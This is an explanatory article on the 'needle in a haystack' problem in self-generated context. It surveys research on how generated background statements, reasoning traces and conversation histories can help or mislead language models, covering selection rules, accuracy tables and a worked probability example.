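# The needle-in-a-haystack problem in self-generated context: why extra generated statements can hide useful evidence from a language model

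## What is the needle-in-a-haystack problem in self-generated context?

A language model often answers a question better if it first writes down some background statements and then reads them along with the question. A few of these statements help, but many do nothing, some point to a wrong answer, and none are labeled. The needle-in-a-haystack problem in self-generated context is the difficulty of benefiting from the few helpful statements when they are mixed in with the rest.

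Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, give a small example. They asked a model whether this sentence is true: "Part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others." It is false, but the model answered yes, with a probability that rounds to 1.00. A second model, GPT-3, had written a sentence of background for the question: "The player with the lowest score wins." With that sentence in front of the question, the first model answered no, again with a probability that rounds to 1.00. Suppose now that GPT-3 had written five sentences:

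1. Most golf courses have eighteen holes.
2. The player with the lowest score wins.
3. Golfers carry several clubs.
4. In most games, the player with the most points wins.
5. Many golf tournaments last four days.

The sentence about the lowest score is enough to answer the question. The one about most games suggests the wrong answer, and the other three are irrelevant. To benefit from the list, a model has to give the lowest-score sentence more weight than the one about most games, and it has no easy way to tell them apart. Checking the facts doesn't help because all five sentences are true. Looking for words that match the question makes things worse, because "points" appears in the misleading sentence and not in the useful one. GPT-3 might also easily have written five sentences that didn't include the useful one.

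### Why one more sentence can change the answer

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, uses Google's estimate that 100 tokens of its Gemini models make 60 to 80 English words. The context is all the text a model reads when it produces its next token, including text it wrote itself. From the context $c$ the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a longer answer $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is the product

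$$p(a \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i \mid c, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

The probability of each token in an answer depends on the context. Adding a statement $k$ before a question $q$ makes the model compute $p(a \mid k, q)$ instead of $p(a \mid q)$, and these probabilities can differ greatly. Liu and colleagues had a model fill in the missing number in a sentence saying that the word "children" means that many kids or more. Without an added statement, the model gave "one" a probability of 0.37 and "two" 0.35. Adding "The word child means one kid" raised the probability of "two" to 0.91, with no change to the model itself. Many experiments of this kind are zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contains no worked examples of the task.

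Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *LINKED*, used this effect to sort statements. They put each question to the model with and without a generated statement. A statement is useful if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and harmful if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the answer stays right, the statement is harmless, and if it stays wrong, useless. The label depends on the model as much as on the statement. For a model that already knows how golf scoring works, the sentence about the lowest score is harmless rather than useful. The sentence about most games could not count as harmful for the model that Liu and colleagues tested, because that model was already wrong without it.

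### Where the phrase comes from

Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, had a language model ask itself questions about a problem, answer them, and use the answers, which they called clarifications, as background. The model could write up to fifty clarifications for each question opening on their list (such as "What is the purpose of"), but it had not been trained to make them relevant or true. Preliminary experiments had already shown that a high proportion were noise. In their closing discussion, they named "the 'needle in a haystack' problem of the clarifications" as a challenge for later work and suggested addressing it with a model capable of "introspection", which they explained as knowing what it doesn't know.

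They did not develop the suggestion, which seems to cover two different abilities. The first is knowing which fact is missing, so that a model could ask for that fact alone and keep the context smaller. The second is predicting how each statement will affect the answer, which a model needs to do to find the useful one among statements already in the context. Early evidence on the first was encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) reported that this kind of self-knowledge tends to improve with model size. Prediction looks harder. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models, among other things, whether an edit to a prompt, such as adding a background statement, would change their own final answer. The models had some skill but made systematic mistakes on simple questions. Further training raised their scores, but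 the gains did not consistently look like introspection. Even perfect prediction would solve only part of the problem, since a model can know that a statement would change its answer without knowing whether the change is for the better.

### The better-known test of the same name

Many readers will know the phrase from a long-document test that appeared three years later. The download page for the test's software, PyPI's *Needle In A Haystack*, describes placing a random fact in a long text, asking the model for it, and repeating this with the fact at different depths and the text at different lengths. The page lists runs on OpenAI's GPT-4-128K on 8 November 2023 and on Anthropic's Claude 2.1 on 21 November. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) reproduces a version adapted from Kamradt's 2023 original. In that version, the inserted fact, or needle, is that the best thing to do in San Francisco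 is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the surrounding text is irrelevant.

By 2025 this had become easy for a good model. McKinnon inserted 20 invented pieces of dialogue into the transcript of the TV series *Friends*, including one about Monica's favourite ice cream (honey lavender), and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 26 questions about them. The model answered all of them correctly at every length that fitted, up to 92% of its 1,048,576-token limit. McKinnon notes that the planted facts were unique and unrelated, and that the test had no competing or conflicting facts.

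Self-generated context is full of competing statements. The model writes both the needle and the haystack, and it may write no needle at all, or several false ones that look just like it, with no answer key to tell them apart. The haystack can also be short. Liu and colleagues usually generated 20 statements per question and stopped each at 64 tokens, for a total of about 1,280 tokens, roughly a thousandth of Gemini 2.5 Flash's context window. A perfect score on the long-document test is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle context it generated itself.

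The sentence about Dolores Park also answers the tester's question directly, so the model need only repeat it, whereas a generated statement usually leaves the model an inference to make. Liu and colleagues wrote examples to guide GPT-3, one of which pairs a question about how many wings penguins have with the facts that birds have two wings and that a penguin is a bird. They advise against simply stating that penguins have two wings.

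Even in a plain document, a model can find a passage and still fail to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, padded each of 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant text. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite all the evidence word for word in 970 of them, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

### One statement at a time, or all at once

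A system can put generated statements to work in two ways. In one-at-a-time use, the model answers the question separately with each statement in view, and a rule picks one of the results. Liu and colleagues ran their model on the bare question and then on the question with each of the statements $k_1, \dots, k_M$, and took the answer that reached the highest probability in any run:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \; \max_{0 \le m \le M} \; p(a \mid k_m, q),$$

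where $k_0$ is no statement at all. Self-talk works on the same principle. *Comprehension Based Question Answering using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2021), a follow-up to it, describes the step as picking one clarification from the list and appending it to the prompt.

In all-at-once use, every statement stands in the context together and the model answers once:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \; p(a \mid k_1, \dots, k_M, q).$$

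Li and colleagues do this with a shortlist. They score the statements, keep the best few and join them into a single passage.

Using the statements one at a time takes $M + 1$ runs and keeps them from crowding one another, but it also prevents the model from combining them. If one statement says that birds have two wings and another says that penguins are birds, neither run contains the whole argument. The method also relies entirely on the rule that picks the winner, and the margin can be small. In the golf example, the model gave "yes" a probability that rounds to 1.00 with the bare question, and gave "no" a probability that rounds to 1.00 with the useful statement, so the right answer could have won by at most half a percentage point under this rule.

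### Three routes to harm

A wrong statement can be selected because the rule of highest confidence picks the statement that makes the model most sure of an answer, whether or not that answer is correct. For example, Shwartz and colleagues asked their model how to sit a baby in a restaurant, with a booster seat and the table as the choices. The model correctly chose the booster seat unaided. When clarifications were added, an irrelevant one about the definition of "a good time" scored highest, and the model chose the table.

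Idle text can also take attention from relevant text. Attention is a set of weights, adding up to one, that determine how much each earlier token contributes to what the model computes next. If a model spread these weights evenly, a statement of ten tokens would hold a tenth of the total in a context of 100 tokens and a hundredth in a context of 1,000. Trained models do not spread them evenly, but a similar decline occurs. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured how much of an opening prompt remains detectable in a model's internal state as the text after it grows, and found a steady decay, slower than the even-spread rate. The models were small and people wrote the text after the prompt, so the result is stronger evidence about length than about self-generated text.

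Du and colleagues report an odd example of the effect of length. They put 25,000 blank spaces between a three-line sum and its question. The model copied out the conditions, correctly worked out that x2 equals 100, and three lines later wrote that it did not have the value of x2. Competition for attention cannot fully explain such failures, because accuracy dropped by a similar amount when they blocked the model from attending to the filler.

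Finally, a model can take its own false statement as evidence. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 said no and justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked in a separate session whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly said no. Across three sets of questions, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false supporting claims when they were presented on their own. A lack of knowledge can hardly explain those errors, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model was keeping its explanation consistent with the answer it had already given.

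That experiment cannot separate the effect of a model's errors from the difficulty of the questions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) came closer in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a long running sum, planted mistakes in the record of the models' earlier answers, and compared accuracy at the same later turn. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Recent models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect, so a model's earlier errors may be less likely to cause new ones than they were in 2023, at least on simple arithmetic.

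### Where models read their own text now

Generated knowledge statements were the original case, and they are still the easiest to study because an experimenter can add or remove them one at a time. Models now produce most self-generated context without being asked for background facts.

Much self-generated context consists of reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal. The model gave a wrong name without a trace, but with one it listed the kings in order and got the right name. But they also found that traces containing invented facts more often end in wrong answers.

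Conversation histories are another source, because a chat model normally rereads all its earlier replies before writing the next. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, describe a user who asked for code using UMAP, a method for mapping complex data into fewer dimensions, and a few turns later asked for t-SNE, a rival method, instead. The model carried a distance setting over from its UMAP code, where it belonged, into the t-SNE code, where it was a bug. With the earlier reply removed, the model wrote correct code. They call this kind of carry-over context pollution. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) puts the claim as an inequality. For conversations in which the user reveals a task bit by bit, with $U_t$ the user's messages so far and $A_{t-1}$ the model's earlier replies,

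$$p(\text{correct} \mid U_t, A_{t-1}) < p(\text{correct} \mid U_t)$$

on average: the model does better without its own replies, because they preserve its early misreadings of the task.

Agents, models that carry out long tasks by calling software tools, accumulate records faster than chats do. Their contexts mix the model's own plans and reasoning with tool output. Huang and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already clear or compress tool outputs and reasoning traces, and truncate the context when it fills up. A growing number of memory tools move the information that would be hardest to reconstruct, such as bug fixes and standing constraints, into files outside the context, where the model can look it up later.

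## What makes a generated clarification useful or distracting?

Shwartz and colleagues tried self-talk on six multiple-choice tests of common sense. They used the small models of the time, mainly GPT-2 in its various sizes, without training them on the tests. Models have grown so much since 2020 that the scores are now of historical interest, but the experiment is still useful for seeing how one generated statement can affect an answer, because each answer depends on a single clarification that a person can read and judge.

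### How self-talk answers a question

WinoGrande, one of the six tests, asks a model to fill a gap in a sentence with one of two names or nouns. One item mentions an internship, and the model has to work out whether Brett or Ian found a job less quickly after graduating. Without self-talk, the model reads the text once with each name in the gap, and the name that makes the text less surprising wins. The measure of surprise is cross-entropy, the average number of bits per token:

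$$CE(t_1 \dots t_n) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1}).$$

A token takes one bit to encode if the model gave it a probability of one half, and three bits if the model gave it a probability of one eighth.

Self-talk adds clarifications to this comparison in three steps.

1. The model asks questions. Shwartz and colleagues wrote a list of openings for each test, such as "What is the purpose of", and the model completes each one five times, adding up to six tokens. One result is "What is the purpose of the internship?"
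2. The model answers its questions. Each question opening has a matching answer opening, here "The purpose of the internship is to", which the model continues ten times, adding up to ten tokens. One result ends "help people find jobs". The completed answer is the clarification, and the model never sees the question again.
3. The model scores every choice with every clarification. If $\text{opt}_i$ is the text with choice $a_i$ filled in and $CL$ is the list of clarifications, then

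$$\text{score}(a_i) = \min_{cl \in CL} CE(\text{opt}_i + cl), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\min_i \, \text{score}(a_i).$$

In words, each choice keeps the score it gets from the clarification that suits it best, and the choice with the lowest score wins. Adding no clarification is always one of the options. Suppose the scores came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Text added | Brett | Ian |
|---|---|---|
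| Nothing | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| The purpose of the internship is to help people find jobs | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| An internship is a kind of job | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The model chooses the answer with the lower score. Without self-talk, Brett scores 3.1 and Ian scores 3.2, so the model answers Brett. With self-talk, Brett scores 2.9 and Ian scores 2.7, so the answer changes to Ian. The rule doesn't check whether the winning clarification is true or relevant, and having more candidates makes it more likely that one of them gets a low score by luck.

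WinoGrande had about six question openings, which allowed around 300 clarifications for a single gap. To keep the clarifications factual, Shwartz and colleagues limited the model to the most likely next tokens. For questions, these were the tokens that together held 20% of the probability, instead of the usual 90%. For answers, they raised the limit to 50%. Early trials had shown that low limits kept the text closer to the model's training data but also made it blander.

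### Gains and losses by test

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the same models without clarifications. Each figure is an average over the scoring models, and each range covers the different sources of text. For comparison, Shwartz and colleagues also took facts from three outside sources: ConceptNet, a database of links between everyday concepts; Google N-grams, a collection of common short word sequences; and COMeT, a model that learned the causes and effects of everyday situations from a purpose-built resource.

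| Test | Subject | Clarifications from language models | Text from outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Causes and effects | +4.4 to +7.8 | +6.9 to +10.3 |
| PIQA | Physical tasks | +3.6 to +4.1 | +3.8 to +4.4 |
| MC-TACO | Time and duration | +1.8 to +3.2 | +1.9 to +3.5 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | +1.7 to +2.2 | +1.2 to +2.7 |
| WinoGrande | Gaps in sentences | −0.3 to +0.1 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
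| CommonsenseQA | General concepts | −4.0 to −3.1 | −3.2 to +0.4 |

The largest gain was on COPA, but it is also the least certain because the set had only 100 questions. The gain on PIQA is more convincing. The best combination of models raised accuracy on held-out questions there from 63.4% to 69.5%. On CommonsenseQA, the best combination lowered accuracy from 34.0% to 26.9%. Shwartz and colleagues don't explain that loss. One possible reason is that the makers of CommonsenseQA chose wrong answers closely related to the concept in the question, so a sentence about the concept can easily make a wrong answer look more likely. On WinoGrande, where each item has two choices, the best model scored 54.8% without clarifications. That is barely better than guessing, so the model may not have understood the sentences well enough for a clarification to help.

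Changing the model that generated the clarifications made surprisingly little difference. On PIQA, text from a cut-down version of GPT-2 added 3.6 points and text from the largest version added 4.0. If the models answering the questions were using the facts in the clarifications, a better source of facts should have added more than an extra 0.4 points.

Shwartz and colleagues also pooled the clarifications from all the sources. This helped only on MC-TACO, where accuracy rose by 7.9 points to 66.7%. They assumed that on the other tests some sources had added noise, "making the whole smaller than the sum of its parts". Because the model still read the pooled clarifications one at a time, the extra ones could not have drawn its attention away from a good one, and could only do harm by getting a lower score than a good one.

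### Clarifications that changed an answer

To find out how the clarifications affected answers, Shwartz and colleagues picked out the ones that had changed an answer. Like Li and colleagues later, they call a clarification useful if it corrected a wrong answer and harmful if it made a correct answer wrong. But they also require it to have had the best score for its question, so that the model relied on it.

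Under this condition, a clarification that would have corrected the answer counts as neither useful nor harmful if another scored higher. The figures therefore don't measure how often the model wrote a needle but didn't select it.

They read up to 25 harmful clarifications for each test, taken from the best combination of models or outside sources, and sorted them by hand into eight types:

- irrelevant to the question
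- nonsensical or ungrammatical
- relevant, but not enough to settle the answer
- factually incorrect, often in support of a wrong choice
- correct, in that it led to a different answer that was also right
- a restatement of the question or its context
- based on the wrong sense of a word
- attached to a faulty question

The first three types made up the majority, so most of the harm came from irrelevant, garbled or insufficient text rather than false statements. In one WinoGrande item, Betty was happy that some children had not been vaccinated and Mary was annoyed. The model had to choose which of them believed that vaccines cause autism. GPT-2 wrote that being autistic means having "problems in social interaction and communication skills". This is on topic and roughly true, but it gives no reason to choose either woman, and the model changed its answer from the right woman to the wrong one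 when the statement was added.

One question was what happened after Islam, described as preaching brotherhood, became popular in a region, and two of the choices involved drinking alcohol. ConceptNet supplied a statement based on the wrong sense of "brotherhood", that brotherhood and alcohol are both likely to be found in a fraternity house.

Of the harmful clarifications, 12.4% supported a reasonable answer that was not the one on the answer key. For example, when the question was what people usually feel when falling in love, one model's clarification was "Suffering from unrequited love", which supported the choice "suffering". Such cases were common in CommonsenseQA and Social IQa but did not occur in WinoGrande, where only one answer can be right. Some of the measured harm on CommonsenseQA and Social IQa is therefore a fault of the answer key.

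Shwartz and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge the useful clarifications, meaning those that had corrected an answer. They sampled up to 50 from each combination of test and source, with three workers on each. The workers rated most of them relevant and factually correct, but only about 40% helpful. In a sample of those rated relevant but unhelpful, just over half answered a question that was itself unhelpful, about a sixth were false, and a tenth contained knowledge that the workers had probably dismissed as too trivial. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that such text can still work by supplying words that make the right choice more probable, without giving any reason for it. Some of these clarifications must also have corrected an answer by chance, since there were hundreds of candidates.

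Useful clarifications may be true more often than harmful ones, but by less than the reported figures suggest. Shwartz and colleagues report that people judged about 60% of the clarifications behind right predictions factually correct, against 12% of those behind wrong ones. The two figures may not measure the same thing. The 60% comes from crowd workers, who found truth the hardest property to judge, and any two of them agreed on it only about 60% of the time. The researchers sorted the harmful clarifications themselves, and the 12% looks like the 12.4% that they filed under "correct". If so, it leaves out true statements that they filed under other types, such as the definition of autism, and the real gap is smaller.

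### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A clarification can be on topic, true, helpful to a person or helpful to the model, and the examples that Shwartz and colleagues give show that it can have some of these properties without the others. The last column of this table comes from their experiment, and the other columns come from an ordinary reading of the sentences.

| Clarification | On topic? | True? | Helps a person? | Helps the model? |
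|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brotherhood and alcohol are both found in fraternity houses | No | Yes | No | No, harmful |
| Derrick wants to go to work with them (in an item where William is the one who wants a job) | Yes | No | No | No, harmful |
| Autism means having problems with social interaction and communication | Yes | Roughly | No | No, harmful |
| A zoo is a place where people can see captive animals (for an item on whether the zoo or the aquarium is indoors) | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
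| "The properties of a you sharpen a pencil" are that it will not break (for an item on sharpening a pencil) | Yes | Too garbled to tell | No | Yes |

The table has no example of text that helps a person but not the model. Research on retrieval, in which a system looks up passages that people wrote and puts them in the context, provides evidence that such text exists. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defined a passage's usefulness to a model as the model's accuracy on the question with the passage minus its accuracy without it. The paper tested four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on passages that human annotators had marked as containing the answer. On two sets of questions from search engine users, only about half of these passages helped a given model.

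The definition explains a good part of the other half, because no passage can help with a question that the model already answers correctly, and on one of the two sets the models answered 25% to 36% of the questions unaided. But the models also got questions wrong even when given the right passage. Zhang and colleagues found that models tended to benefit from passages whose wording they predicted well and to fail with passages whose wording they predicted poorly, even where the evidence was comparable. Each model did best with the passages that had individually helped it, second best with the human choices, and worst with passages that had helped another model. The first result is partly a product of the selection, which kept only passages that had already led the model to a right answer. The last is harder to dismiss, and it means that a clarification that is useful to one model can't be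 assumed to help another.

Text can also help a model more than it helps people. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained models on questions about overlapping events, each with a reasoning trace and the right answer. They tried several kinds of trace and asked 100 people to rate how easy the traces were to follow. In three of the four models they compared, the long, meandering traces of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave the best accuracy. People rated these the hardest to follow. They rated short traces that a program had built to be correct as the easiest, but these led to the lowest accuracy.

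Bhambri and colleagues trained models on traces that were deliberately wrong but ended in the right answer. With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was 63.9% after training on wrong traces and 52.9% after training on correct ones. But correct traces did better on a second set of questions, and also with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, where they led by 82.0% to 79.3%. These results concern text that a model learns from, not text that it reads just before answering. A model can learn during training to ignore what a trace claims, as Bhambri and colleagues think theirs did, but a model reading an unfamiliar clarification has had no such training.

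### Does it help to ask simpler questions?

The kind of question the model generates for itself might help identify useful clarifications if neither truth nor relevance does. Pritish Sahu and three colleagues tried this approach in *Comprehension Based Question Answering using Bloom's Taxonomy*. Teachers use Bloom's taxonomy to rank comprehension skills, and its first three levels are remembering a fact, understanding it and applying it.

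Sahu and colleagues started from a well-known mistake by GPT-3, which wrote that a drink of cranberry and grape juice would be deadly. When they asked it directly, the model correctly answered that each juice is safe and so is the mixture, so it had the facts but had not used them. They proposed that a model needs "proximal context", meaning clarifications one level simpler than the question. For example, establishing whether the mixture is poisonous (understanding) helps the model work out what happens to someone who drinks it (applying).

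To test the idea, they assigned a level to each of the self-talk openings. "What is the definition of" is level 1, "What is the main purpose of" is level 2 and "What might have caused" is level 3. They rated WinoGrande as a level 2 test and the other three tests as level 3. They limited the model to clarifications from one level at a time and compared the results with those it got when it could choose from all levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over repeated samples of clarifications. An asterisk marks the level just below that of the test.

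| Test and model | Questions used | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, Distil-GPT2 | 235 | 54.7 ± 3.6* | 52.5 ± 3.1 | – | 53.2 ± 1.8 |
| WinoGrande, GPT-Neo | 1,230 | 54.8 ± 0.5* | 54.8 ± 0.3 | – | 54.6 ± 0.5 |
| Social IQa, Distil-GPT2 | 58 | 43.7 ± 2.1 | 48.0 ± 1.1* | 44.4 ± 1.8 | 44.5 ± 0.1 |
| Social IQa, GPT-Neo | 1,334 | 47.3 ± 0.1 | 48.4 ± 0.5* | 48.1 ± 0.1 | 48.7 ± 0.4 |
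| COPA, Distil-GPT2 | 11 | 46.0 ± 14.7 | 53.1 ± 12.5* | 40.8 ± 15.2 | 54.9 ± 0.9 |
| COPA, GPT-Neo | 96 | 65.6 ± 0.0 | 70.8 ± 1.4* | 70.8 ± 0.0 | 70.8 ± 0.0 |
| CommonsenseQA, Distil-GPT2 | 68 | 26.5 ± 3.3 | 28.1 ± 1.2* | 25.6 ± 3.4 | 29.9 ± 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-Neo | 1,118 | 38.0 ± 6.0 | 43.2 ± 0.2* | 42.3 ± 0.8 | 40.6 ± 3.6 |

On the three level 3 tests, level 2 clarifications beat level 1 clarifications with both models. Clarifications from just below the question's level did at least as well as those from the same level in all eight comparisons, though the lead on WinoGrande with GPT-Neo was only 0.01 points.

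Most of the differences are too small to rely on. Many of the ranges overlap, and the samples for Distil-GPT2 are tiny because a question counted only if the model had produced a valid clarification at every level. On COPA that left about 11 of 100 questions, so a single question shifts the score by about nine points. On Social IQa it left 58 of 1,954, and level 2's lead over level 3 is about two questions. The standard deviations also understate the uncertainty, since they reflect only variation from resampling the clarifications, not from which questions were in the set.

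The design has other weaknesses. In Social IQa, level 1 had only one opening ("What did [NAME] do?"), while level 2 had seven and level 3 had eleven, so level 1 may have done badly because the model had far fewer clarifications to choose from. This can't explain the results on CommonsenseQA or COPA, where level 1 had the most openings. One author, a former teacher, assigned the levels and two other authors checked them, so nobody outside the project has confirmed the labels.

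Keeping the model to the recommended level was not clearly better than letting it choose freely. It did better in four rows, worse in three and the same in one. Sahu and colleagues also removed the option of adding no clarification, so their results can't show whether any level was better than adding none. The idea is still plausible, but the experiment gives it only weak support.

### When generated text passes for relevant text

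A model might ignore distracting text by recognising that it is irrelevant to the question. By 2020, there was evidence that a model could do this with text from other sources but not with generated text.

In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words and to predict whether one passage follows another or comes from somewhere else. They gave it factual sentences with a missing word, such as the field in which Allan Sandage works, and added one of several kinds of passage. The generated passages were five-sentence continuations of the question, written by a separate 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on news articles.

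BERT classified passages about a different subject as continuations only 10% to 14% of the time, and adding them lowered its accuracy by just half a point on average. It classified the generated passages as continuations 95% to 97% of the time. The text generated for Sandage, an astronomer, was about how many hours a week he works and whether he gets paid, and it said that he does not have a car. BERT gave this text the highest possible score as a continuation, and its top prediction for his field was finance. With a retrieved passage about the discovery of variable stars, its top prediction was astronomy.

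On the largest set of questions, the generated passages corrected 7.0% of BERT's answers and turned 8.2% from right to wrong, while retrieved passages corrected 17.2% and turned 6.3% wrong. Generated text often helped, but it hurt slightly more often. Petroni and colleagues think that BERT's judgement of whether two passages belong together normally limits the influence of irrelevant text. This protection fails with generated text because a language model writes by continuing what came before, so its output nearly always looks like a continuation, whether or not it contains anything useful or true. BERT's high ratings of the generated passages can't be a preference for its own words, because it didn't write them.

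Larger models had a similar weakness a few years later. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested models on questions paired with two passages, one generated by a model and one from Wikipedia, and kept only questions for which exactly one passage led to the right answer. On a set of real search questions, GPT-4 was right 91% of the time when only the generated passage led to the right answer, but 18% of the time when only the Wikipedia passage did. It had answered every question in that second group correctly when given the Wikipedia passage alone. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models scored between 15% and 22% on the same kind of question across two datasets.

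The researchers had matched the passages for length and shuffled their order, so neither can explain the models' preference for the generated passages. The preference persisted even when the generated passage contradicted the model's own knowledge, so that knowledge alone can't explain it either. They identified two causes. The Wikipedia passages were excerpts that often broke off mid-thought, while the generated ones were complete. The generated passages also resembled the question more closely, even when they were wrong. The larger this difference in resemblance, the more strongly the models favoured the generated text.

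## Does picking the most confident answer find the useful statement?

A system that uses generated statements one at a time can compare the answers they lead to and keep the answer in which the model is most confident, without having to judge the statements themselves. This raises accuracy on most tests, but it also selects some misleading statements, and past a certain number, adding more statements can lower accuracy.

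### How generated knowledge prompting works

Liu and colleagues call their version of this method generated knowledge prompting. GPT-3 writes the statements, from a prompt that contains an instruction, five example questions, each with a helpful fact, and the new question. A second model then answers once with each statement and once with none, and the choice that reaches the highest probability in any run wins. With statement $k_m$ in front of question $q$, the probability of a choice $a$, with tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$, is

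$$p(a \mid k_m, q) = \frac{\exp s_m(a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp s_m(a')}, \qquad s_m(a) = \sum_i \log p(a_i \mid k_m, q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

The division makes the probabilities of the choices add up to one, so confidence here is relative. A choice can score 0.9 even if the model gave every choice a low probability before the division, as long as the probabilities of the others were much lower.

Sometimes a very small difference in probability decides the answer. One question was how many legs an easel can have, if not four. Given only the question, the model gave "two" and "three" a probability of 0.45 each and answered "two". GPT-3 then wrote that a tripod is a kind of easel, which is backwards but helpful. With that statement added, the probability of "three" rose to 0.46, and it became the model's answer.

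The table gives accuracy in per cent. T5 is a Google model with 11 billion parameters, and the other two are versions of it trained further on question answering.

| Test | Answering model | No statements | Generated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense (missing numbers) | T5 | 64.1 | 72.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | T5 | 39.9 | 47.3 |
| QASC (school science) | T5 | 44.9 | 55.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | UnifiedQA | 85.2 | 85.3 |
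| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (true or false) | Unicorn | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| QASC | UnifiedQA | 76.7 | 80.3 |

Accuracy rose in every row, though hardly at all in the fourth. On QASC's development questions, T5 scored 48.2% alone, 58.3% with generated statements, and 76.9% with the facts that the test's makers had used to write each question. The generated statements therefore achieved about a third of the improvement that those facts gave. In the other cases, either GPT-3 had not written a useful statement or the rule had not selected it.

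Two language researchers also rated a sample of selected statements that had changed an answer. They judged 93% of the statements that corrected a wrong answer to be helpful, but only 21% of those that made a correct answer wrong. The statements the rule rejected were only slightly less factual and helpful than the ones it selected. GPT-3 seems to have written mostly good statements for these tests, so the rule had few bad ones to reject.

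A follow-up, *Rainier* (2022), trained a small model to write statements, rewarding it when a statement moved the answering model towards the right choice. *Rainier* used the same selection rule, with 10 statements per question, and average accuracy on five tests rose from 55.1% to 60.4%. With this training, the rule still selected many harmful statements. In an annotated sample of selected statements, 420 had corrected a wrong answer and 246 had made a right answer wrong.

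### Do more statements help?

Extra statements help up to a point. Liu and colleagues tested T5 on QASC with different numbers of statements. Accuracy rose at first, levelled off at 20 statements, and declined beyond that. They suggest that the longer lists contained more noise. This was one test with one answering model, so the number may differ in other cases, but a simple calculation shows why a peak could occur.

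To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model gets a question wrong on its own. Each generated statement has a 5% chance of being useful and a 2% chance of being misleading, which here means making the model very sure of a wrong answer. The rest have no effect. If the statements are independent, a list of $M$ statements has a $1 - 0.95^M$ chance of containing at least one useful statement, a $1 - 0.98^M$ chance of containing at least one misleading statement, and a $0.98^M - 0.93^M$ chance of containing at least one useful statement and no misleading ones.

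| Statements | At least one useful | At least one misleading | Useful and none misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 18% | 33% |
| 24 | 71% | 38% | 44% |
| 50 | 92% | 64% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 87% | 13% |

Past a point, generating more statements mostly adds risk. Going from 50 statements to 100 raises the chance of a useful statement by 7 percentage points and the chance of a misleading one by 23 points.

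How much this matters depends on the selection rule. A perfect rule would find the useful statement whenever there was one, so its accuracy would follow the second column and never fall. A rule that picked a misleading statement whenever there was one would follow the last column, which peaks at 24 statements. Real rules lie between these two. The peak's closeness to the 20 that Liu and colleagues found is a coincidence, because the numbers here are invented and different ones would move the peak.

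Independence is the least realistic assumption in the example. The model knows the subject of some questions well, but doesn't know or is wrong about the subject of others. Suppose that half the questions have a 10% chance of a useful statement on each draw and the other half have no chance. The average is still 5%, but 50 statements now include a useful one for only 50% of questions instead of 92%, and further draws add almost nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that such differences between questions can only lower the average chance of a success.

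Strong models can be very consistent in their mistakes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sampled five answers to each question of the American law school admission test. When a leading model missed a question, it typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. If the same is true of background statements, a model with a false belief will write it repeatedly, and misleading statements will accumulate on the questions where the model most needs help.

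### The luck of the highest score

A confidence score is a noisy measure of whether an answer is right, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in business decisions. They considered options of equal value whose estimates were right on average but had normally distributed errors. On average, the highest of three estimates was 0.85 standard deviations too high, and the highest of ten was 1.54 too high. For 100 estimates, the figure is about 2.5.

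The effect does not depend on the options being equally good. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the winner's true value is at most that of the best option. The winner's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own, and the best option's error averages zero.

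Suppose that, on average, a useful statement raises the score by two standard deviations and an idle statement doesn't raise it. A single useful statement then outscores every idle one about 66% of the time when there are 10 idle statements, but only about 32% of the time when there are 100.

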